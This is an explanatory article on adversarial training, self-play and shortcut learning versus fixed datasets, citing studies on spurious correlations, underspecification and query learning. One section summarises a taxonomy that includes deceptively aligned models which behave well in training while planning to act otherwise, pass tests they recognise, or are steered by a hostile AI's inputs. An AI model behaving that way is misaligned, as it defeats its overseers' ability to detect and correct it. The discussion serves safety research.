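# Adversarially generated training examples versus fixed labelled datasets

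## Fixed datasets, adversarial generators and self-play

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked with the animal they show or emails marked as spam. These examples usually form a fixed labelled dataset, which somebody collects before training and which does not change in response to the model's mistakes. In adversarial training and self-play, what the model trains on next depends on its current state. An adversarial generator is a person, a program or another model that produces inputs that make the current model fail, and adversarial training means training on those inputs. In self-play, copies of one model, or two roles that one model plays, create training situations for each other, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself.

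These alternatives attract interest partly because fixed data has a weakness. When two properties of the inputs are present or absent together in nearly every example, a model can learn to rely on the wrong one and still score well on the data.

### What training minimises

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a survey chapter for particle physicists, explain the standard procedure with the task of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. A simulator produces *n* examples. Each has an input *x*, the readings of the detector's sensors, and a label *y*, which is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The model is a function *f* with many adjustable internal numbers. A loss function *L* scores how far the model's output on an example lies from the label; the chapter uses the squared difference. Training changes the internal numbers in many small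 steps so as to bring down the average loss over the whole collection:

average loss = (1/*n*) × [ *L*(*y*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) + … + *L*(*yₙ*, *f*(*xₙ*)) ]

The designer wants to minimise the expected loss over the distribution of inputs the model might receive. That distribution is unknown, so training minimises the average loss over *n* samples instead. Practitioners also hold back a test set of examples from the same source that are not used in training. If the loss is much higher on the test set than in training, the model has fitted peculiarities of the training examples. The mix of inputs may also differ between training and use, which is called distribution shift, and a test set from the original source cannot detect it.

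The average depends only on the model's outputs, so two models that give the same outputs on all *n* examples get the same score, however they computed them.

### Dogs and an artefact

Suppose researchers want a program that recognises dogs, but all their dog photographs, and none of their others, have gone through a preprocessing step that leaves a high-frequency pattern too faint to see. "Contains a dog" and "contains the pattern" then fit the labels equally well. This example comes from a reader's comment on *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes. According to the reader, the training data has fixed something the researchers meant to leave open, namely how an image was processed.

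The dog is the intended feature, the property the designers want the answer to depend on. The pattern is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but is not the intended one. The two are co-occurring features. Separating them requires a distinguishing example, an input for which they indicate different answers, such as a dog without the pattern or a cat with it. Neither the collection nor a test set split off from it contains any. A model that uses only the pattern therefore scores perfectly on both, then fails on pictures from somebody's phone.

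The terms "shortcut" and "intended solution" come from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the positions no longer matched. A convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut, so the rule a model learns depends on its architecture as well as the data. Later research has studied the same problem under other names, including spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever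 Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) aims to unify this research, and gives harm to patients as one reason the problem is urgent.

Something very close to the dog case has happened to programs that detect AI-generated images. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined GenImage, a large collection for training such detectors. Its real photographs were JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail to save space, and its generated images were PNG files, which discard nothing. Compressing the generated images made detectors classify them as real, but that alone proves little, since compression may also erase the traces of generation. The researchers therefore tested real photographs that had never been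 compressed, which have no such traces. One detector classified 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression.

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) produced the effect deliberately. They trained detectors on 800 real photographs and 800 matching generated images. One detector was trained on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones, and another on the reverse. On new images, compression shifted the first detector's predictions towards "real" and the second's towards "generated". On a scale from 0 to 2 measuring how strongly compression biases predictions towards one class, the two scored 1.059 and 0.876. A third detector, trained on images of both classes compressed by random amounts, scored 0.053. Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors for similar biases from compression, resizing, rotation and loss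 of colour, and found none entirely free of them.

Test sets can carry the same flaw. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) checked the first 250 images of each class in a standard set of 2,000 real and synthetic faces. The real images all had the same compression settings in their file headers, and the synthetic images all had a different set, so a program could sort them from the headers alone. Their best detector was nearly perfect on this set and indistinguishable from chance on 80 screenshots. Screenshots are all recompressed, so the drop may come from the lost compression cue or from the change of subject matter. Singh and colleagues note that re-encoding both classes identically would show which, but that they have not done so.

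Models not built for forensics can also pick up processing traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 general-purpose image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier given only those numbers could often tell how strongly an image had been compressed. For encoders trained to match pictures with captions, its accuracy could exceed 80% across six compression levels. Object recognition changed markedly when the traces were correlated, positively or negatively, with the objects in the pictures.

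People can often fix a fixed dataset by hand once they have noticed a shortcut in it. The randomly compressed training images in *BIAS-ID* are one such fix. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and image size from GenImage, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points. An adversarial generator is most interesting when nobody has noticed the shortcut.

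### Who chooses, who answers, and whether the choice adapts

Methods for producing training examples differ in what chooses the inputs, what supplies the answers, and whether the choice of inputs depends on the model's current state. The *answer source* is whatever supplies the answers. It can be a person, a program, the rules of a game or a judge model.

| Method | Who chooses the inputs | Who supplies the answers | Does the choice adapt to the current model? |
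|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dataset | The collector, before training | Human labellers, existing records or a simulator | No |
| Adversarial perturbations | An algorithm that alters existing inputs within a set limit | The label of the unaltered input, carried over | Yes, usually at every training step |
| People writing examples to fool a model | Writers who see the model's predictions | The writer, with other people checking | Only if the developers retrain the model between rounds |
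| Adversarial design of simulated environments | A program that sets the layout | The simulator's reward function | Yes, as the learner improves |
| Self-play | The model itself, as opponent or as setter of problems | The rules of the game, or a program that checks solutions | Yes, since both sides are learning |

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an existing input, calculated to raise the model's loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes training as two nested searches. The inner search finds the change that raises the loss most within a stated limit, and the outer search adjusts the model to withstand it. In the dog photographs, the inner search could scramble the high-frequency pattern and leave the dog intact, so the label "dog" would still be correct. The limit is meant to keep the label correct, but it also confines the search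 to pictures close to those the researchers already have.

People can write a wider range of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. They gave each writer a passage and a target answer and asked for a statement that the model would misjudge. The writer saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked every statement that had fooled the model, a third broke ties, and the researchers discarded examples without agreement. They trained a new model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

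The retraining matters to the table's third question. Static adversarial data is written to fool one frozen model, while dynamic adversarial data is written to fool a model that improves as it is retrained. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares both, over 20 rounds, with examples written without a model to fool. Writers fooled the frozen model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the updated model less and less often.

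For a program that acts, such as one that steers through a maze, the input is a whole situation and the answer takes the form of a reward. The counterpart of an ordinary dataset is a fixed distribution from which mazes are drawn at random. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduces PAIRED, a method in which an adversary builds the environments instead. An adversary trained only to make the learner fail could build a maze with no exit. PAIRED therefore has a second learner attempt the same environment, and the adversary looks for environments where the second learner does well and the first does badly. The difference between their returns (total rewards) estimates the first learner's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return in an environment and the return that its current policy, or way of acting, achieves.

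Older forms of self-play need no separate problem designer, because each player's moves create the positions the other must handle. Recent work on reasoning language models splits the roles. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the proposer is rewarded for problems the current solver finds difficult, and a gate decides which problems enter training. But difficult problems may not be the ones worth learning from. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer when training on its problem would push the solver in the same direction as training on reference solutions. For programming tasks, these solutions come from a fixed external set of problems, so the method still uses a fixed dataset to measure what helps.

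A well-chosen input helps only if its label is correct. Suppose a generator produces a picture of a cat with the pattern. If a person labels it "not a dog", the example counts against the shortcut. A second classifier trained on the same photographs might well label it "dog", and training on that label would reinforce the shortcut. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explicitly state a similar dependence for simulated environments. Their method does not require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but it assumes that training can reach situations that distinguish the shortcut from the intended goal, and that the reward in those situations is reliable. They acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in just these corner cases.

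### What adversarial training is meant to catch

Barnes offers what she calls a rough taxonomy of reasons for adversarial training, sorted by what is wrong with the model. In one case, the model has learned a "stupid heuristic" that matches the right answer only because of an arbitrary correlation in the dataset. Her example is an image classifier that attends to high-frequency noise. The generator has to find inputs on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. These failures need not be serious, as long as they help the model learn the correct pattern.

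A deceptively aligned model pursues a goal that its designers do not share, and performs well in training because doing so serves that goal. It plans to behave differently in situations where that would serve the goal better. To catch it, a generator has to make the model believe that such a situation has arrived. Developers could then detect the deception and perhaps train it away. Barnes softened her wording on this point after a reader remarked that one cannot fool every model every time.

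Her taxonomy also covers a model that is generally sound but misbehaves on rare inputs, such as a sequence from a hostile AI that leads the model to start helping that AI. Finally, a model with entirely the right aims may still crash a car because it fails to recognise an oncoming one. For both kinds of failure, Barnes would focus the search on the most consequential cases, since brief lapses that do little harm matter less.

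In the co-occurrence problem, a model learns a heuristic that relies on a pattern found alongside the label. This differs from incompetence because the model may detect the pattern without error. An incompetent dog classifier tends to misclassify blurred or badly lit dogs whether or not the pattern is present, whereas the errors of one that relies on the pattern depend on whether it is present. *BIAS-ID* uses this difference to measure how compression affects detectors of generated images. If compression moves the scores of both real and generated images towards uncertainty, the detector has only lost evidence; if it moves both towards the same verdict, the detector has been using compression as evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a similar distinction for agents, between failing to act capably in a new situation and capably pursuing the wrong goal there.

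Strategic good behaviour resembles the co-occurrence problem from outside, since in both cases the model scores well in training and behaves differently later. But a classifier that relies on the pattern has no plan, and the example that exposes it is, in Barnes's terms, a "surprise" to the model. A cat with the pattern will expose it every time. A deceptive model may know what its designers want, and can pass any test that it recognises as one. Evidence that a method separates dogs from artefacts is therefore only weak evidence about whether it would uncover deception.

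Barnes discusses a model that classifies a person who has been shot as not injured. The model may lack a proper concept of injury or not know what guns do, which would be a capability failure. It may understand what its designers want but pursue something else, which would be an alignment failure. Or it may have the full concept but "think" that its designers care only about injuries from swords and knives, because those caused almost all the injuries in its training data. Barnes is unsure how to classify this last possibility, which is another example of the co-occurrence problem. She asks whether the problem should grow or shrink as models become more capable, and leans towards shrink, because a more capable model will be better at guessing what people want and at asking when uncertain. That is plausible for a model with broad knowledge of people and their purposes. But a classifier trained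 only on the dog photographs has no basis for such a guess, and making it more capable could just make it better at detecting both the dog and the pattern.

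## Why a fixed dataset leaves co-occurring features unseparated

### When the features never come apart

In the dog photographs, the rules "contains a dog" and "contains the pattern" give the same answer on every picture the researchers can collect. The two rules therefore have the same average loss on any sample and the same expected loss over the whole source, whatever the loss function. More examples help with overfitting because a small sample misrepresents its source, but here even an unlimited sample would not separate the rules. Choosing carefully which pictures to label would not help either, because the source contains no dog without the pattern. Only something from outside the source can separate the rules: a picture taken elsewhere, the designer's own knowledge, or a bias in the learning method. The same argument applies to agents that learn goals in simulated environments.

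Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection *D*. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, and cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine that difference but not β or *D* separately. A β of 0.3 per day with infections lasting 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does a β of 0.15 with infections lasting 20 days. Both fit the early counts, but the model predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. The paper shows two fits whose predicted peaks are orders of magnitude apart, and the fitting procedure returned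 one or the other depending on its starting value of *D*. Later case counts do separate β from *D* as susceptible people run out, but a collection of dog photographs from one source never gains the data needed to separate its co-occurring features.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They connect this problem to positivity, a condition in causal inference that requires every relevant combination of features to have some chance of occurring. The dog photographs violate positivity because a dog without the pattern has no chance of appearing in them.

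Sometimes relying on a shortcut improves predictions even on new data from the training source, so the usual measure of success favours the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may reflect things a doctor knew about the patient that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate model for that source has to use the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regularised linear regression between reliance on a shortcut and test loss.

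### What breaks the tie

Chance can help decide which of several co-occurring features a model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test pictures from ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. Larger models first trained on about 300 million other images also varied more on the distorted pictures than on the ordinary ones.

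Chance can also determine how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. The same researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times, then made 20 versions from each run by training it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy across the 100 versions ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers also measured how closely each version's association of occupations with "he" or "she" followed the real proportion of women in those jobs, and this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Versions with nearly identical accuracy could therefore follow quite different rules. The experiments do not demonstrate an exact tie between those rules, because nobody established that the training data contained no examples that distinguish them.

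Simplicity is a more systematic tie-breaker. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in bands, or "slabs", needs several. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, and found that trained networks used only the simplest feature, even when it competed with 249 complex ones. They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, where one feature needed one piece and another needed two. After training, the weight on the simpler feature was larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of input coordinates.

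In their experiment with images, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify these images perfectly, and all relied on the digit. Replacing the lower halves at random left their predictions essentially unchanged. Yet one of the networks got 95.4% right when trained only to tell the cars from the trucks, so it was able to learn from the photographs. This preference for simpler features would help if the designers wanted a digit reader. It does harm when a shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, which is common because patterns and backgrounds tend to be easier to detect than animals.

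These experiments are from 2020 and used networks that are small by present standards. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give a more detailed account, with a proof, of how the leaning toward a shortcut arises. They study inputs made of *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither coordinate alone helps predict the label. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. All the other coordinates are random. They train a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training in small steps, each based on one batch of examples.

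Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR rule can grow by similar proportions at each step. The shortcut also receives a fixed addition that is larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, and this early advantage determines which one the network learns. The network soon classifies nearly all the examples confidently from the third coordinate, so its loss on them becomes very small, as do the weight updates that would have taught it XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

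The theorem allows some distinguishing examples, but only if their share λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger, constant shares, some of the network's neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. With a large enough share, the network learned to classify both kinds of example correctly. Each training step used fresh examples, so the failure at small λ does not come from memorisation, which is an additional risk when the dataset is fixed.

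### A hundred exceptions in ten thousand

Suppose the researchers have 10,000 pictures, and in 100 of them the pattern does not match the animal. The rule "contains the pattern" is now 99% accurate. A common loss for such tasks is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A model that uses only the pattern minimizes its average loss by answering with 99% confidence. Its loss is then about 0.01 on each of the 9,900 ordinary pictures and 4.6 on each exception.

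With this loss, each picture adjusts the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. At the start, when the model gives both labels 50%, the pictures together push it towards using the dog with a strength of 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000. Once it relies on the pattern, the strength falls to 9,900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.99 = 198. The push from the 100 exceptions has nearly doubled, but the push from the 9,900 ordinary pictures has almost vanished because the loss on them now barely changes.

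A push of 198 is weak, but in principle it could teach the model about dogs if training went on for long enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar work out how fast this would happen in an idealised network with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has settled, the weight on the XOR rule grows at a rate proportional to

*R*(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) × log[(1 − λ)/λ].

When exceptions make up 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the data, *R* is about 0.40, 0.09 and 0.014 respectively. It is zero only when there are no exceptions. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the push calculated above divided by the number of pictures, which is 198/10,000 when exceptions make up 1%.

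However, a large network can reduce the remaining loss without learning about dogs. It can memorise each of the 100 exceptions by an incidental detail, such as a red lead or the corner of a sofa. The training loss then approaches zero, so further training barely changes the model, and it still relies on the pattern to classify new pictures.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training would end there because large networks lean towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. Suppose the best dog detector the network could learn would misjudge 300 of the 10,000 pictures, perhaps because some dogs are blurred or half hidden. The network would then have to memorise 300 pictures if it relied on dogs, but only 100 if it relied on the pattern. In the paper's simulations with 3,000 examples,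 larger models did worse on the exceptions only when the exceptions were rare enough and the shortcut was clear enough compared with the intended feature.

An ordinary test set is more useful here than when the features always occur together, because a fresh sample of 10,000 pictures would contain about 100 exceptions, and the model would get most of them wrong. But its overall accuracy would still be close to 99%, compared with 97% for the dog detector, so a developer who compared only overall accuracy would keep the wrong model.

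Researchers therefore often report *worst-group accuracy*. They sort the test examples by label and shortcut (dog with pattern, dog without, and so on) and give the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. Waterbirds, a popular benchmark, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In its standard training set, the bird and background don't match in 240 of 4,795 pictures (5%). Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied that share and tested the resulting classifiers on both the usual backgrounds and plain grey ones.

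| Training pictures in which bird and background agree | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Performance on the usual backgrounds falls steadily as the exceptions disappear. On grey backgrounds it hardly changes, so even the network that never saw an exception could recognise the birds, but it misclassified them when the background suggested the other class. However, this network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds on varied backgrounds, so it may not have learned to recognise birds from the Waterbirds pictures.

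Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images like the stacked digits and photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 0% when the features always occurred together, but the networks learned the intended feature well when 1% of the examples were exceptions. Shah and colleagues got a less hopeful result when they tested a simple feature that was right 95% of the time against complex ones that were always right. Their networks fitted between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples but scored only about 95% on new ones, and accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled. The same networks could reach 100% when that feature was removed. Here even 5% of exceptions was too few, so the difficulty of the intended feature matters as well as the number of exceptions.

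### Remedies that leave the dataset fixed

Giving rare exceptions more weight in training does little once a network has memorised them, because their loss is then close to zero and stays small when multiplied. This method, called reweighting, multiplies the loss on each group so that all groups contribute equally. In the dog example, each exception would count as much as 99 ordinary pictures. Sagawa and colleagues tried reweighting on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only about 1% of the pictures showed blond men. The error on the worst group was 25.6% in the smallest network, but rose above 60% in networks large enough to fit every training picture.

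Discarding ordinary examples until the groups were equal in size worked better. On average and on the worst group, a large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it with reweighting. With fewer ordinary examples left, relying on the shortcut no longer spares the network much memorisation. Discarding and reweighting both need distinguishing examples and someone who knows the shortcut to mark which training examples have it.

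Kirichenko and colleagues train a classifier in the ordinary way, then discard its final layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. They train a new final layer on a small set in which every group is equally large. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new layer gave up a background cue that is usually right. In some of the digit experiments, retraining recovered the intended feature even though the original training data contained no exceptions, because the earlier layers had computed the feature without the final layer using it. Retraining worked less well on images of a digit above a photograph of a car or truck when the two features co-occurred perfectly. The balanced set must still contain distinguishing examples, so the method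 moves the need for them to a later stage that takes less computation, and it still requires labels for the shortcut.

Several methods try to avoid needing group labels by treating a model's mistakes as a sign of the rare group. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, got only 32.9% from it, against 32.2% for ordinary training. They trained every model from scratch and used no knowledge of the shortcut when choosing settings. Since both conditions changed, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. But Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that Just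 Train Twice and similar methods rely on group labels for tuning, even though people often describe them as needing none.

Gourabathina and colleagues propose a method called MARLA, which they also test without group labels. They train a classifier on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%, giving more weight to examples where it assigns the correct label a low probability. They then find the few directions in the network's internal features along which those examples vary most, and learn a small correction restricted to those directions. With no group labels for tuning, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. On one set of intensive-care records, it scored 6.1 points higher than ordinary training, which reached 72.1%. The designer does not have to name the shortcut, but the held-out data must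 contain examples where the shortcut fails. If the shortcut always co-occurs with the intended feature, a model that uses it makes no mistakes on the held-out data for MARLA to learn from.

Methods that find the shortcut automatically have the same limit. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training texts and proposes superficial cues, each written as a test that a computer can run, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The program keeps cues that are statistically associated with a label, then checks whether the classifier still tends to predict that label for training texts that have the cue but a different label. After a further check with edited texts, the remaining cues define the groups for retraining the last layer. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on a test designed to expose superficial reading of sentence pairs. On CivilComments, a collection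 of online comments labelled toxic or not, worst-group accuracy reached 70.1%, matching the result with hand-made group labels.

The first check needs texts in which the cue and the label disagree, so it can't be run if they never do. An optional filter also discards any cue found in nearly every example of a class, on the assumption that the cue is probably part of the class's definition. This filter would discard the pattern in the dog photographs. The data alone can't distinguish a shortcut that always occurs with the label from a feature that defines the class.

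An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given input. A generative classifier learns how probable different inputs are under each label, then chooses the label that makes the given input most probable. This requires modelling the whole input, so training does not stall once the classifier has found the shortcut. Li and colleagues built such classifiers from standard image and text generators. Compared with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% to 79.4% on Waterbirds, from 50.5% to 69.4% on CelebA, and from 53.3% to 61.4% on CivilComments, though overall accuracy on CivilComments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Measurements during training supported the explanation, because the adjustments prompted by common examples faded quickly in the ordinary text classifier but not in the generative one.

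This method doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut, but it still depends on exceptions, as Li and colleagues' simplified model shows. In that model, the intended feature is a number that averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut has the right sign in 90% of cases, and the rest are exceptions. A simple generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, weights each feature by the distance between the class averages divided by the variance within a class. With ample data, the intended feature adds about 89 points towards the correct label of a typical exception. The shortcut adds points towards the wrong label: about 4 if exceptions make up 10% of the data, 50 if they make up 1%, and 500 if they make up 0.1%. The classifier would therefore get exceptions right at 1% but wrong at 0.1%. With no exceptions, the shortcut does not vary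 within a class, so its weight grows without limit. Li and colleagues found a similar reversal when they made the intended feature noisier, with ordinary classification then doing better on both common and rare examples.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, changed only the learning rate, which is the size of the training steps. They trained several kinds of network on CelebA, Waterbirds and artificial datasets in which 2.5% to 10% of examples were exceptions to the shortcut. Higher learning rates generally improved accuracy on test data where the shortcut no longer helped, up to the point where training became unstable. High rates also compared favourably with other standard adjustments, such as penalties on large weights.

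The proposed explanation is that large steps quickly make a model very confident, including on the exceptions it gets wrong. In the dog example, the 100 exceptions account for about 4.6 times as much loss as the 9,900 ordinary pictures at 99% confidence, and more than 2,000 times as much at 99.995%. The exceptions then dominate the next adjustments and can break up the part of the network that relies on the shortcut. With small steps, the network can keep that part and memorise the exceptions. In the experiments, the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training strongly predicted final accuracy, though Barsbey and colleagues say they are far from a complete explanation. Using large steps requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but in a dataset without exceptions, greater confidence in the shortcut only lowers the loss.

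Fixed data therefore fails completely only when it contains no examples where one feature appears without the other. Reweighting, retraining and large steps then have nothing to amplify, and the outcome depends on the model's inductive biases and what it learned from other data. When such examples are present but rare, the failure is partial, and a better training method can recover much of the lost accuracy without new inputs.

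## What a search for counterexamples adds in theory

### Proposing a rule and getting a counterexample

When two features always occur together in a dataset, finding a single input that the model gets wrong can be enough to separate them. Angluin (1988) formalised this idea in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The learner makes an equivalence query by proposing a rule. If the rule is right on every possible input, the teacher says yes and learning ends. Otherwise the teacher returns a counterexample, an input on which the proposed rule and the true rule disagree. The teacher may pick any counterexample, even the least helpful one, and a learning method counts as successful only if it works whatever the teacher picks.

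Suppose each input consists of ten variables, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, each equal to 0 or 1. The true rule is a conjunction, which outputs yes exactly when every variable on some list equals 1, and the learner considers only rules of this form. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. The true list contains only *x*₁, but in the data collected beforehand *x*₂ always equals *x*₁.

The learner starts with all ten variables on its list. Whenever the answer to an example is yes, it crosses off every variable that equals 0 in that example, since the true list cannot contain them. If the data is varied, the learner soon crosses off *x*₃ to *x*₁₀. But *x*₂ equals 1 in every yes example, so the learner keeps the rule "*x*₁ and *x*₂" no matter how much of this data it sees.

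Now the learner proposes "*x*₁ and *x*₂" to a teacher. The proposal is wrong on the 256 inputs where *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, because it gives no when the correct answer is yes. The teacher returns one of these inputs, and any of them lets the learner cross off *x*₂, which leaves the true rule.

This procedure never needs more than ten counterexamples, even with no starting data. The learner removes a variable from its list only when it has proof that the variable does not belong, so the list always contains the whole true list. Its rule can therefore wrongly answer no but never wrongly answer yes. This means every counterexample is an input whose correct answer is yes and on which some listed variable equals 0, so each one removes at least one of the ten variables.

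Angluin shows that the procedure amounts to a majority vote among the remaining rules. If every listed variable equals 1, all the remaining rules output yes. If some listed variable equals 0, at least half of them output no, because each rule that omits the variable can be paired with an otherwise identical rule that includes it and outputs no. A counterexample thus eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so at most ten counterexamples are needed to reduce 1,024 rules to one.

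A learner gains much more from the counterexample than from being told whether its proposal is right. Suppose a rule may also require some variables to equal 0. Angluin proves that if the teacher says only yes or no to each proposal, a learner may need 1,023 queries for ten variables, even if it can also ask for the answer to any input it chooses. With counterexamples, crossing off requirements takes at most eleven queries. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. It shows that without counterexamples, no learner can identify them in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with their size.

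Some counterexamples, however, give the learner very little information. Suppose the true rule gives yes for exactly one of the 1,024 inputs, and the learner may propose only rules of this kind. The teacher can respond to each wrong proposal with the input it names and the answer no. Each reply eliminates only one candidate, so learning can take 1,023 proposals. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, point out that a teacher who chose at random among the learner's mistakes would do far better. A wrong proposal disagrees with the true rule on only two inputs, the one it names and the correct one, so each reply has an even chance of revealing the answer.

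Braverman and colleagues prove a more general result for what they call symmetric generators, which choose among the inputs on which two rules disagree without regard to which rule is the learner's. With such a generator, the expected number of proposals is proportional to the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts one answer at a time. In the example with a single yes input, this dimension is 1. A generator rewarded only for making the model fail need not be symmetric, and may keep producing failures from which the model learns almost nothing.

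### When random examples do as well

Equivalence queries require a teacher who can recognise a perfect rule. Angluin shows that random examples can stand in for this teacher when the learner only has to be accurate on the distribution that the examples come from. To check its *i*th proposal, the learner draws

*q*ᵢ = (1/*ε*) × [ln(1/*δ*) + *i* × ln 2]

labelled examples at random, where *ε* is the error rate it can tolerate and *δ* is the acceptable chance of ending with a worse rule. Any example that the rule gets wrong serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops. A rule with an error rate of *ε* or more passes the *i*th check with probability at most *δ*/2ⁱ, and over all the checks these probabilities add up to no more than *δ*.

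For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the first check takes 369 examples. The conjunction learner makes at most eleven proposals, so checking them all takes at most about 7,900 examples.

But if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal throughout the source, "*x*₁ and *x*₂" makes no mistakes on that distribution and so passes every check. If instead one input in 10,000 has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, a check with 1,000 examples would find a mistake only about one time in ten, and the rule would easily meet the 1% target anyway. A search for counterexamples therefore adds most when rare mistakes do serious harm, or when the model will receive inputs that the original source never produces.

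A learner can need far fewer random examples than counterexamples from an unhelpful teacher. When only one input has the answer yes, the number of random examples needed by Angluin's method for learning from them grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the number of equivalence queries can double with each extra variable. The random method is allowed to miss the yes input if that input is rare enough.

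### Searching against many rules at once

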